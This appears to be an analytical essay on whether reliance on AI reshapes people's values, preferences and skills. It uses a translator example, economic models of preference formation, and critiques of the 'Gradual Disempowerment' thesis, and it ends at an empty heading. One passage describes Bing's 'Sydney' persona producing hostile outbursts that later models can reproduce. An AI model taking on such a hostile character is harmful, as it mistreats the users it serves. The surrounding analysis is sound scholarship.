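# Does Dependence on AI Systems Change Human Values, Preferences and Skills?

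## What it would mean for AI to change what people want

A person depends on AI if their income, decisions or performance would suffer markedly without it. People draft and search with AI at work, software ranks and schedules some of them, and some of what they produce now goes through a machine before a person reads it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether markets and factories change people themselves or only the circumstances in which they act, and the same question now applies to AI. If AI changes only prices and opportunities, people can return to their old ways when the incentives disappear. They may not want to if it has changed their preferences, and may not be able to if it has changed their skills.

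### How many people the question concerns

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running record of workplace use, 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was most common in technology (44% of employees), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranged from 8% to 17% in other industries. The overall figures are compatible with *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 US adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month.

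Most people who use AI probably don't depend on it, though. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort or collaboration. The workers most likely to depend on AI are the 9% who told Lazer and colleagues that it saves them eight or more hours a week. They account for more than half of the hours saved, and each would lose about a working day a week without the tools.

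Outside work, the numbers are larger but less precise. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Of these users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on it for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These self-reports may be accurate, but nobody tested what the users could still do alone.

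### Behaviour, belief, preference, value and skill

A translator in China who used to translate every text unaided might now spend the day correcting machine output, which the trade calls post-editing. Many translators have made this change. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a report in the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, cites figures for China that Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, gave in June 2026: about 40% of translation tasks are machine output plus post-editing, nearly 30% involve no human translator, and 99.1% of professional translators work with machines in some way. In Europe, *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites surveys that found over 30% of professional translation businesses using machine translation in 2023 and over half in 2025.

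The translator's behaviour is what she does, which her invoices record, and it has clearly changed. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, such as how many errors a machine draft contains. Researchers can ask about beliefs in a survey, preferably by asking for a number that somebody can check. A preference is a ranking of options that she would act on, given her beliefs and constraints. A value is a goal, such as security, achievement or care for others, that is broader and longer-lasting than a preference and guides her choices across many situations. Her skill is what she can do without the tool.

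Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but this works only if the options stay the same. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* and found that those at agencies and corporations often work strictly within the tools prepared for them. Their use of those tools reflects the preferences of the agency or corporation more than their own.

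Asking people directly what they want is also a problem, because the way a question is asked can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of experiments showing this. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and they may rank options differently depending on whether they choose, rate or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that people partly construct their preferences as they answer and act. They also sort preferences into four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identities up to values, and they treat values as relatively persistent. A finding about one layer therefore does not carry over to another. For example, someone who uses a chatbot because they are tired has shown a momentary want, but perhaps not anything about their goals, identity or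 values.

Researchers can measure a change in skill by testing a person on the same kind of task without the tool and comparing the result with that person's earlier score. Without the earlier score, they can't tell deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had, from never having acquired it. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes new translators who cannot get work without experience or experience without work, because the cheap jobs on which beginners used to practise now pay so little. A weak test result from one of these newcomers would show a lack of training, while the same result from an experienced translator would suggest that their skill had declined.

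### The Schwartz questionnaire

For values, the standard instrument comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, works in a tradition that treats values as the criteria by which people judge actions, people and events. The theory identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. They fall into four broad groups:

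- Openness to change covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.
- Conservation, its opposite, covers security, conformity and tradition.
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.
- Self-transcendence, opposite self-enhancement, covers benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature).

Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Our translator feels the first conflict if steady checking work would pay the rent but translating a difficult novel would let her work in her own way.

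The current version of the questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, splits the ten values into nineteen and gives each of them three items, 57 in all. Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how similar that person is to them. Researchers then usually subtract the respondent's average over all the items from their score for each value. If the translator averages 4.0 overall and 5.0 on the security portraits, her score for security is +1.0. Researchers do this because some people agree strongly with everything, and because, as Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a value's importance lies in its standing relative to the others. The circle offers a further check, since a real shift towards achievement and power should come with less relative weight on benevolence and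 universalism, which are on the opposite side.

Rahman and colleagues also separate a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which changes slowly over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment, which respond to context. A single questionnaire completed right after an hour with a chatbot measures a mixture of the two. To show that values have changed, a researcher needs scores from before and after the chatbot use, a later follow-up, and a comparison group.

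Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not enough, because the two groups differ to begin with. Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, and YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* shows that people who write with AI are mostly not the least confident writers. If users cared more about achievement than non-users, it might be because they were already ambitious and started using AI for that reason.

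### Three kinds of dependence

People can depend on AI as a tool, as a boss or as a customer, and the incentives differ.

The familiar use of AI is to do one's own tasks. Gallup found that employees who use AI turn to it most for writing and editing (51%) and for search or research (49%). The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* summarises an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey, which found that AI had replaced some tasks that 27% of people who use it at work used to do themselves, while 21% had taken on new tasks. The obvious risk is to skill, since a person who hands over a task stops practising it.

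An AI system can assess or manage people who never open a chatbot. Suppose an agency's software scores each translation and sends the next job to whoever scores best. The translator's income now depends on her scores, whether or not she uses AI herself, so she has a reason to write whatever scores well. If short, plain sentences do, she may write them all day and go back to long ones in her letters. That would be strategic adaptation, in which people change their behaviour to gain a reward but their underlying preferences stay the same. She might also come to believe that the score defines good translation, which the literature calls value capture. Gallup's figures on use exclude people in this position who do not use AI themselves, so they understate how many people the question concerns.

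The last kind of dependence is producing work that AI systems use or pay for. Peng points out that developers have trained machine translation on large numbers of copyrighted translations, so translators have been supplying it for years, often unintentionally. Web writers are in a similar position. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that in March 2025 people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked through to other websites less often than people who didn't. For a growing part of what web writers publish, the reader that matters is the system writing the summary. It is easy to see how this changes writers' incentives, but harder to establish whether it changes what they think is worth writing.

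### One translator, four explanations

Return to the translator who has stopped translating unaided. Her choice comes down to simple arithmetic. Let unaided work pay *p* yuan per thousand characters, at a speed of *s* thousand characters an hour, and let checking machine output pay *q* at a speed of *c*. Let *m* be the hourly pay she would give up for the sake of doing her own translating, a negative number if she would rather not do it. She keeps translating unaided as long as

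*p* × *s* + *m* > *q* × *c*

In this example, she starts with *p* = 350, *s* = 0.4, *m* = 20, *q* = 50 and *c* = 2. The rates of 350 and 150 yuan in the table fit those in the Huxiu article, but the other numbers are invented. Any one of four quite different events would lead her to switch.

| Event | What changes | Unaided work, yuan per hour | Checking, yuan per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 140 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
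| New prices | The unaided rate drops from 350 to 150 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 100 |
| New beliefs | She thinks she can check 4,000 characters an hour instead of 2,000 | 140 + 20 = 160 | 200 |
| Lost skill | Her unaided speed halves | 70 + 20 = 90 | 100 |
| Changed preference | *m* goes from 20 to −50 | 140 − 50 = 90 | 100 |

Someone who saw only how she spends her day could not say which of these had happened.

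When a translator leaves the profession, lower pay is the first explanation to consider, because rates have certainly fallen. Written translation in China used to pay between 350 and 500 yuan per thousand characters and now pays between 150 and 200, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网), though foreign companies' retreat from the country contributed to the fall along with AI. Chechelnitsky and colleagues note that 36% of 787 members of a translators' trade organisation in Britain reported job losses from AI. The test is to restore the old rate, for long enough that the translator can count on it, and see whether she returns. Regret can also be a clue that a preference has survived. Tianyi, one of four translators in the Huxiu article, moved to another line of work but still takes the occasional interpreting job and regrets giving up the dream because of the market. By this account, Tianyi's preference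 for interpreting has hardly changed despite the move.

Testing whether a new belief changed someone's behavior takes information instead of money. A translator can easily overestimate how fast she checks machine drafts. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, relays experts' warnings that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. A researcher could plant known errors in the drafts and show her how many she missed. If she slows down, recalculates whether checking saves time, and goes back to translating, a mistaken belief was responsible. If she missed almost none, her belief was right, and it was the technology that changed.

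A test for lost skill would give her a new text to work on without the machine, then have markers compare the result with her work from before the switch, without knowing which is which. If she has lost skill, restoring her old rate would not be enough to make her return to working without the machine, or not soon, but a period of paid practice might be.

A changed preference is harder to identify because it is the explanation left when the other explanations fail. There is a case for it if the translator is paid her old rate, knows how many errors she makes, translates as quickly and as well as ever, and still picks the machine draft. The case is stronger if she also declines to translate unaided when no money is at stake, such as when a friend wants a poem translated. Even then, her values may not have changed. Checking machine drafts may leave her evenings free for her parents, who have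 always come first. A change in values should appear in choices unrelated to translation and in her scores on the Schwartz questionnaire.

The interviews by Chechelnitsky and colleagues give some reason to doubt that values have changed much so far. Translators of all ages and specialisms, including those who work with machine output, repeatedly described the care they took over quality. But they were volunteers, some recruited through the first author's network, and translators who had stopped caring would be less likely to volunteer. The researchers also interviewed each translator only once, so the interviews cannot show whether their values changed.

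One explanation can also lead to another. A lower rate pushes her into checking. After months of checking, she works more slowly unaided, and she comes to dislike a task she now does badly. Kanwal and Tran also describe how people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A change that began with prices could therefore become a change in preference, and only someone who had followed her throughout would be able to tell.

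### Where the two positions part

On one view, that is normal. Its proponents think preferences are endogenous, meaning that they are partly produced by the economic and social arrangements people live in, and they expect an economy full of AI systems to change what people want as well as what work they do. On the other view, human values are stable, and prices, information and opportunities fully explain the translator's story; the strictest version holds that tastes never change at all. Much of the disagreement is about facts. The two sides disagree about whether a change lasts after the incentive or tool that produced it is gone, what the record of earlier technologies and jobs shows, how far unaided skills decline, and whether conversation with an AI system can shift values without any incentive. Experiments alone can't settle the rest of the disagreement. Suppose the translator ends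 up content with checking because translating was no longer within her reach, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. She has what she wants, but people who agree on every fact about her may still disagree about whether she has lost something.

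## How work and income can change preferences: the economic models

A claim that AI will change what people want has to explain how. Paying a translator to correct machine drafts changes her working day, but it takes some further process to change what she would choose if the old pay came back. Adam Smith, Karl Marx and Friedrich Hayek all believed that markets shape character. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, objected that most writers who held this view never explained the process, and described five ways markets could shape preferences. Most economists at the time took tastes as given, a practice that George Stigler and Gary Becker had defended in 1977.

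Bowles uses "preference" to mean any lasting reason for behaviour, including values and habits as well as rankings of options. The reason must also explain what a person does outside the situation in which they acquired it. Strategic adaptation, such as hurrying only while an agency uses software to pay workers for speed, therefore does not count.

### Bowles's five channels

People choose differently when an institution frames the same options differently. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran experiments in which one player proposed how to share ten dollars with another. In one version, proposers got their role by luck and were told they were dividing ten dollars. In another, they won the role in a trivia quiz and the experimenters called the game an exchange. Proposers offered significantly less in the second version. Bowles thinks that people are already both selfish and generous, and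 that market-like settings bring out the selfishness. Framing would change preferences only if people kept choosing the same way after the frame was gone, and Bowles knew of no evidence that they do.

Rewards can also displace inner motives. In many experiments, people who agreed to do something for a reward came to like it less, even if the reward was only a token. William Upton tested this outside the laboratory in 1974 with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered money. The offer made donation substantially less likely among people with a strong record of giving, and seemed to make it slightly more likely among the weakly motivated, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. A similar reaction may explain why parents at Israeli day-care centres came later after the centres began fining them for lateness.

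Close supervision and imposed deadlines, like payment, appear to reduce people's intrinsic motivation. A translator who loves her work might therefore love it less once software times every paragraph, while a colleague who never cared for it has little enjoyment to lose. But Upton's study does not show that the loss of motivation lasts, because he recorded whether people gave blood when offered payment and did not ask them again after withdrawing the offer.

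The third channel involves norms such as honesty and trust. People benefit from following these norms when they keep dealing with the same people, when others hear how they behaved, or when trustworthy people mostly deal with each other. The norms can also spread because groups that have them do better than groups that don't. Bowles argues that markets weaken all of these supports, because market dealings tend to be brief and impersonal and anyone can enter or leave. The exceptions are markets in which buyers can't check what they are getting. In Thailand, wholesale buyers of rice can easily judge its quality and trade impersonally, while buyers of raw rubber can't judge its quality at the time of purchase and rely on sellers they trust. Translation has been more like rubber, since many clients can't read the result. If software could score translations cheaply and well, clients would have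 less reason to stay with a translator they trust, and translators would gain less from a reputation for care.

Bowles adds that people copy what is common as well as what pays. Suppose that a share *p* of translators follow an old norm of checking every line, and the rest follow a new norm of checking only what the software flags. Let α be the weight that people give to conformity as opposed to pay, σ the strength of the pull towards the commoner norm, and *k* the share at which this pull vanishes. In Bowles's model, the new norm spreads only if its advantage in pay is greater than

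α × σ × (*p* − *k*) / (1 − α)

With invented values of α = 0.5, σ = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, the new norm needs an advantage of 0.16 to spread when 90% of translators follow the old one, but only 0.04 when 60% do. A profession could therefore ignore a modest incentive for years and then change quickly when the incentive grew a little. Equal pay would not reverse the change once only 10% still followed the old norm, because the old norm would then need an advantage of 0.16 to spread.

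People also learn from the tasks they do. In the 1960s, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave groups of people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. They never mentioned family or way of life, but found that people's attitudes on such subjects had shifted. The usual explanation is that people generalize from what works on the task. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, suggested instead that people change their opinions to fit what they do. For example, a factory worker promoted to foreman suddenly gives orders all day, which conflicts with the opinions he held as a worker, so he adopts other foremen's opinions. Under either explanation, a translator who switches to checking machine output could come to think like a checker. Consistent with this, surveys by Melvin Kohn and colleagues found that people with more say over their work also valued independence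 more in their children.

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer came closer to testing whether such learning outlasts the incentive. Their subjects played a game in which each member of a group of five could keep money or contribute it to a common fund. In the standard version, a selfish player contributes nothing. In a modified version, the experimenters assigned the payoffs to the group's members at random afterwards, so even a selfish player did best by contributing everything. After eight rounds, everyone played the standard version for another seven. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, players who came from the modified game now contributed significantly less than those who had played only the standard version, and said that they had thought less about fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that these players had not learned to think about ethics because a well-designed incentive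 had made it unnecessary. The effect continued after the incentive was removed, but the experiment measured it only within a single laboratory session.

The last channel is how children are raised. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies in 1959 and found that a society's economy predicted fairly accurately whether it trained children to comply or to assert themselves. Hunter-gatherers stressed independence, while stratified farming societies stressed obedience. In modern economies, much of this training has passed from families to schools. Bowles compares two American studies from the 1970s, one of employees and one of high-school students, in which supervisors and teachers rewarded the same traits. People whose peers called them dependable and punctual did well, while those described as creative or independent did badly. Schools may thus prepare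 children for the jobs that exist, although Bowles concedes that rewarding a trait does not necessarily produce it.

Bowles acknowledges that few of the five channels have enough evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew how long a trait lasts after people leave the environment that produced it. The theory is most vulnerable on this second point. If people returned to their old behaviour as soon as they got back their old tasks and pay, and had never carried the new behaviour into the rest of their lives, then the institutions would have changed only their incentives.

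### Parents who prepare children for a job

In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) modeled how parents raise their children to explain why the middle classes built the factories of the Industrial Revolution, even though landowners held most of Britain's wealth. They argue that the two classes had taught their children different preferences for generations because they expected the children to earn their living in different ways.

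In the model, an adult earns *w*₁ when young and *w*₂ when old. Patience, *B*, is the weight that the person gives to later life, which leaves 1 − *B* for early life. Ignoring leisure, a job is worth

(1 − *B*) × log(*w*₁) + *B* × log(*w*₂)

The logarithm means that extra income matters less to people who already have a lot. Parents give their children's happiness a weight *z*, between 0 and 1, and can make an effort to raise a child's patience. In each generation, the return on that effort depends on *z* × log(*w*₂/*w*₁). If pay is flat, the logarithm is zero and the effort has no return. Patience is worth more when pay rises more steeply, and a patient child is more likely to choose a job in which it does. Families that start out identical can therefore come to differ in both their patience and their jobs.

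The taste for leisure, *A*, works in a similar way. People who live on wages alone work a fraction 1/*A* of their time, or 80% if *A* is 1.25. A landowner with the same taste works less, because some rent comes in without any work. If supervising the estate full-time would add twice the guaranteed rent, the landowner works only 30% of the time. A child who will have so much free time gains more from learning to ride or play music, so landowning parents make more effort to teach such things.

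The history fits the model reasonably well. Artisans typically spent five or six years as apprentices and at least three or four more as travelling employees before they could hope to open a shop, while the incomes of landowners and farm labourers were fairly flat. In a sample of people who founded large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, 85% came from the middle class and 2.3% from the peerage and gentry. Younger sons of landowners had no estate to run, yet none of the Cambridge graduates in another sample, most of them from landowning families, went into business or banking before 1850. Nobody measured the patience of eighteenth-century landowners, so Doepke and Zilibotti infer it from the landowners' debts and reluctance to invest. They acknowledge that a social norm against trade would explain much of the same behaviour, but point out that gentlemanly tastes kept spreading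 after aristocratic privileges had lost their value.

### If long training stops paying

This paragraph applies Doepke and Zilibotti's model to AI, which they were not writing about. Suppose AI lets beginners do much of what experts do, and long training therefore pays less.

In the paper's simulation, *z* is 0.5, trained workers earn 1 when young and 2 when old, and untrained workers earn about 1.4 throughout. With these settings, a trained family's patience settles at about 0.6. For a child with that much patience, the trained job is worth 0.6 × log(2), or 0.42, and the untrained job is worth log(1.4), or 0.34, so the child trains. If trained workers' pay when old fell below about 1.75 and nothing else changed, the untrained job would be the better choice, and parents who foresaw this would have no reason to teach patience.

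Their children don't become impatient at once, because they still pick up some patience by imitation. In the simulation, half of the gap between a family's patience and the untaught level of 0.4 disappears in each generation, so patience falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0.45. Suppose that experts' late pay then returns to 2. If this happens after one generation, the children will choose to train again by a small margin, since 0.5 × log(2) is 0.35. After two generations they won't, because 0.45 × log(2) is only 0.31, and parents would have to teach patience again before the old incentive worked. Doepke and Zilibotti chose these values for illustration, so the example shows how a preference could outlast its cause but doesn't show how likely that is.

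AI could also increase patience. If AI cut beginners' pay but not experts', as the Huxiu article suggests it has in Chinese translation, income would rise more steeply over a career. Parents would then have more reason to teach patience, as long as families could still afford to choose the job. We can't tell what the model implies for AI without knowing which part of a career AI makes less valuable.

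The argument also depends on young people being unable to borrow freely against their future earnings. If they could, they would take the job with the highest lifetime pay and spread their spending over the years, and a steep income path would no longer require patience. Doepke and Zilibotti note that medical students can now get loans and credit cards. The effect should therefore be weaker in rich countries today than it was among apprentices.

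The model would be hard to defend if parents kept teaching the same things after their children's prospects had clearly changed, or if patience differed as much between occupations where borrowing is easy as where it is hard. A Danish experiment cited by Doepke and Zilibotti found that highly educated adults discounted the future at rates about a third lower than other adults. This is consistent with the model, but the reason may be that patient people stay in education longer. A better test would follow families whose children's prospects changed for reasons outside their control.

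### Parents who want children like themselves

The parents in Doepke and Zilibotti's model judge their children's lives by the children's own preferences. In Bisin and Verdier's *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), parents are just as loving but judge by their own preferences, which the paper calls imperfect empathy. The two models differ on what a translator would do if she valued craft above everything but the economy had stopped paying for it. Doepke and Zilibotti would expect her to prepare her child for the jobs that exist. In Bisin and Verdier's model, she still wants her child to value craft, and she tries harder to pass that value on as people who share it become rarer.

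Suppose that everyone has one of two traits, *a* or *b*. People with trait *a* value quick results most, and people with trait *b* value craft most. Over a generation,

change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*ₐ − *d*_b)

Here *q* is the share of people who have trait *a*. A parent with trait *a* passes it on directly with probability *d*ₐ, and a parent with trait *b* passes that trait on directly with probability *d*_b. In the simplest version, these probabilities equal the parents' effort. If a parent does not succeed, the child copies an adult chosen at random.

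The equation is easier to follow with a thousand families of one parent and one child. Let *q* = 0.2, *d*ₐ = 0.5 and *d*_b = 0.25. Of the 200 parents with trait *a*, 100 pass it on directly. The other 100 children copy a random adult, and 20 of them get trait *a* that way. Of the 800 parents with trait *b*, 200 pass it on directly. The other 600 children also copy a random adult, and 120 of them get trait *a*. In total, 240 children have trait *a*, so its share rises from 20% to 24%. The equation gives the same increase, since 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.04.

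If the difference in effort stays at 0.25, trait *a* spreads until everyone has it. But parents have less need to make an effort when most other adults will teach the same thing anyway. In the model that Bisin and Verdier (2023) summarise in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, parents choose an effort proportional to the share of people who do not have their trait, and to how much they would mind a child without it. This dislike is *V*ₐ for parents with trait *a* and *V*_b for the others. The population settles at a mixture in which the share with trait *a* is *V*ₐ/(*V*ₐ + *V*_b). With *V*ₐ = 0.4 and *V*_b = 0.35, the difference in effort again starts at 0.25, but it shrinks as the trait spreads, and the share settles at 53%.

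| Generation | Share with trait *a*, fixed effort | Share with trait *a*, chosen effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 38.4% |
| 6 | 51.4% | 41.1% |

The second version explains why minorities survive. Bisin and Verdier write in their survey of the field, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, that much of the research began from the persistence of ethnic and religious traits across generations. The second version also implies that an AI economy would not wipe out a value just by ceasing to pay for it. Income does not appear in the equation. Work can affect *q* only indirectly, for example by changing how much time parents have for their children or how much they care what their children become.

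This survival depends on minority parents making more effort than majority parents. In a variant of Bisin and Verdier's model where they don't, parents can pass a trait on directly only when a role model outside the family shares it. Teaching is then hardest for small minorities, and a trait that falls below a certain share of the population dies out. So the prediction that minority traits survive would be wrong if parents with a rare value gave up on teaching it, or if they taught it hard and most of their children still adopted the majority's value. If parents had no direct influence on their children's values, *d*ₐ and *d*_b would both be zero, and the equation could not explain any change.

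### How fast each process could work

With fixed effort, trait *a* needs six generations to reach a majority, or about 150 years at 25 years per generation. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 0.25, so a difference in effort of 0.25 moves the share by at most about six percentage points per generation. If surveys found that a fifth of adults had changed a basic value within ten years of starting to work with AI, teaching by parents could not be the reason.

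Children would change faster if the adults they copied were not a random sample. Suppose schools or the media chose role models so that half of them had trait *a*, although only 20% of adults did. In the example of a thousand families, 700 children copy someone other than their parent, and 350 of them would pick up trait *a*. With the 100 who learned it directly, 45% of the children would have the trait after one generation, instead of 24%. Bowles describes universal schooling as a change of this kind, because it places children with teachers selected from, or by, dominant groups.

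Doepke and Zilibotti say the process they model takes from two or three generations to a few centuries. It can begin sooner, because every parent can respond immediately to a new income path. But adults in their model never change their tastes, so even a sudden collapse in the return to training would not affect workers' patience until today's children had grown up.

Only Bowles's other channels could change people who are already working. A new frame can alter a choice within minutes, and Breer and Locke shifted attitudes with less than four hours of tasks. Conformity among colleagues could spread a new norm through a profession in a few years. *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2026) extends the pair's earlier approach to people who switch from one identity to another, which allows change within a person's lifetime. These fast processes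 are the most relevant to the translator, but Bowles could not say how long any of the changes would last after she left the job.

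## The argument that an economy run by AI would change human values

The translators, landowners and parents in the economic models all live in an economy that runs on human work. Their pay may fall and their tasks may change, but somebody still has to train them, hire them and sell them things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. It argues that AI could end this dependence through ordinary competition, without a machine rebellion or a plot.

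Most of the paper is about power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps eventually the means to survive. But people can lose influence and keep their values. The paper gives the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists now make more elaborate traditional work than ever and reach a wider public, while their cultures have little influence on the states around them. Further argument is needed to show that a loss of power would change what people want and what they can do.

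### The argument in seven steps

The paper's own list has six claims, all about influence. Rearranged for values and skills, the argument runs like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. (The need is observed. That it explains the service is an interpretation of history.)
2. AI will do most of this work better or more cheaply. (Forecast.)
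3. Institutions that need people less will do less to educate them and give them what they want. (Forecast, with oil states as a precedent.)
4. People and firms will stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to take over, even before it does. (Forecast, with some early signs.)
5. Creators will make more of their work for AI systems as these become a larger part of the audience. (Partly observed.)
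6. Culture will come to favour whatever AI systems easily understand and pass on. (Forecast.)
7. People take many of their values from the culture around them, so their values will change too. (Observed of culture in general, a forecast about AI.)

### Why institutions serve people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues infer from this that people mostly produce for other people, who can buy things because they work. States have also needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to this need. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

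The figures show dependence, but depending on people has never been enough to guarantee that they are treated well. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, who could not leave or refuse. People seem to be safer when they can withhold something that others need, such as labour, taxes or votes. AI would weaken strikes and resignations, as the paper notes, but votes might still protect people with no labour to withhold. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The order may therefore matter a great deal, and a country that has strong institutions before AI runs its economy could fare better than the example of the oil states suggests.

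### Abilities that nobody pays to develop

Kulveit and colleagues call the fourth step anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training as a translator costs a student 200,000 yuan in fees and lost pay, and then raises her income by 40,000 yuan a year. She needs five years of work to break even. If she thinks there is a fixed chance *h* each year that AI will take over the job, she can expect about 1/*h* years of work. She trains if *h* is 10%, because she expects to earn an extra 400,000 yuan over ten years, but not if *h* is 25%, because she expects only four years of work and an extra 160,000 yuan.

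These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates two features of the argument. First, the student gives up translation because of what she believes about the future, even if the machine never arrives. Second, her preferences haven't changed, and she hasn't lost a skill, since she never had it.

According to the paper, the process would reinforce itself, because firms that can't find trained people have more reason to automate. But a shortage could also raise pay and draw students back. If so few students trained that the extra pay rose to 60,000 yuan a year, four years of work would bring in an extra 240,000 yuan, and training would be worthwhile again. Pay would rise only if clients still needed something that the machines couldn't supply. For preferences to change as well, something like Doepke and Zilibotti's mechanism would have to follow, with parents no longer teaching the patience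 that long training requires.

### Culture with a machine audience

Steps five to seven treat culture as a kind of evolution. Ideas, practices and values compete, and those that people copy most become common. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this process used to work roughly in people's interests, because useful practices helped the communities that had them do well and so spread further, and the spread of harmful ones was limited because a community they ruined could no longer pass them on. If AI systems can create and spread culture themselves, an idea can survive without healthy people to pass it on.

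AI systems would not have to be most of the audience for this to matter. Imagine two styles of writing. Human readers pass on the subtle style 1.2 times for every time they pass on the plain one. AI systems pass on the plain style 1.3 times for every time they pass on the subtle one. If *a* is the share of the audience that is AI, and each kind of reader passes on its less favoured style at a rate of 1, the plain style spreads faster when

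1 + 0.3*a* > 1.2 − 0.2*a*

This holds once *a* is above 40%. The style people like less would begin to win while people were still the majority, because their preference is weaker than the machines'. The threshold would be higher if the human preference were stronger.

Creators already adjust videos and posts to suit recommendation algorithms, and AI summaries give web writers a similar incentive. There is less evidence that machines select culture by their own standards. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did spread through machines, but companies disliked it and now usually modify their products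 to keep it out, which suggests that human selection was still the stronger force.

The last step of the argument is the least supported. Kulveit and colleagues are right that culture shapes values, and they note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. But people may write plainly for machines only as a strategy, without their values changing. The paper has no measurements of anyone's values before and after contact with AI, and no estimate of how fast they would change. Its conference version, *Position* (2025), is labelled as a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

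### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, argues that values follow production, and that each of the main ways people have captured energy favoured the values that suited it. Foragers, who hunt and gather, mostly disapprove of rulers and of large differences in wealth. Farming societies mostly approved of both, and of men's authority over women. People in fossil-fuel societies reject political and sexual inequality, put up with a fair amount of inequality in wealth, and are less tolerant of violence than either of the other groups.

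He attributes the change in values mainly to competition between societies, which didn't require anyone to plan the change or even notice it. Large-scale farming required people to accept orders and heavy labour, and families with land to pass on cared a great deal about who their heirs were. Societies that approved of hierarchy therefore grew and displaced those that didn't. Later, when factories and large markets developed, societies had an advantage if they let people, including women, move, study and choose their work.

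If, as this account holds, liberal values spread partly because industrial economies needed educated workers and free consumers, an AI-run economy that needed neither would stop rewarding societies that held those values. People would not necessarily drop them soon. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrial societies took about two centuries to reach their present views.

The book also prints replies by four critics. Richard Seaford, a classicist, objected that prevailing ideas often serve a ruling class rather than a whole society, so it is misleading to say that an age gets the ideas it needs. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubted that such broad categories capture what life in these societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would become of modern values if the systems that supply our energy collapsed.

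The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made the objection most relevant to AI. She distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and argued that people can hold a value only while they believe it is justified. A peasant who concluded that his respect for lords existed only to keep the farms running would have a reason to give it up. Similarly, people who noticed that they had begun to value whatever an AI-run economy rewards could ask whether those things are worth valuing, and Morris's mechanism would work less smoothly on them than on people who never asked.

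Another problem is that almost any values found among farmers can be made to look suited to farming. The theory needs cases that could count against it, and the Gulf monarchies are a good one. They use as much energy per person as any societies on earth, yet they have kept hereditary rule and, in Saudi Arabia until recently, strict limits on what women could do. Morris could reply that their wealth is only a few generations old. Kulveit and colleagues' version explains these states more directly, since they got rich without needing much work from their citizens. If that explanation is right, values depend on how much an economy relies on people's work, which AI might change.

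### Machines that make machines

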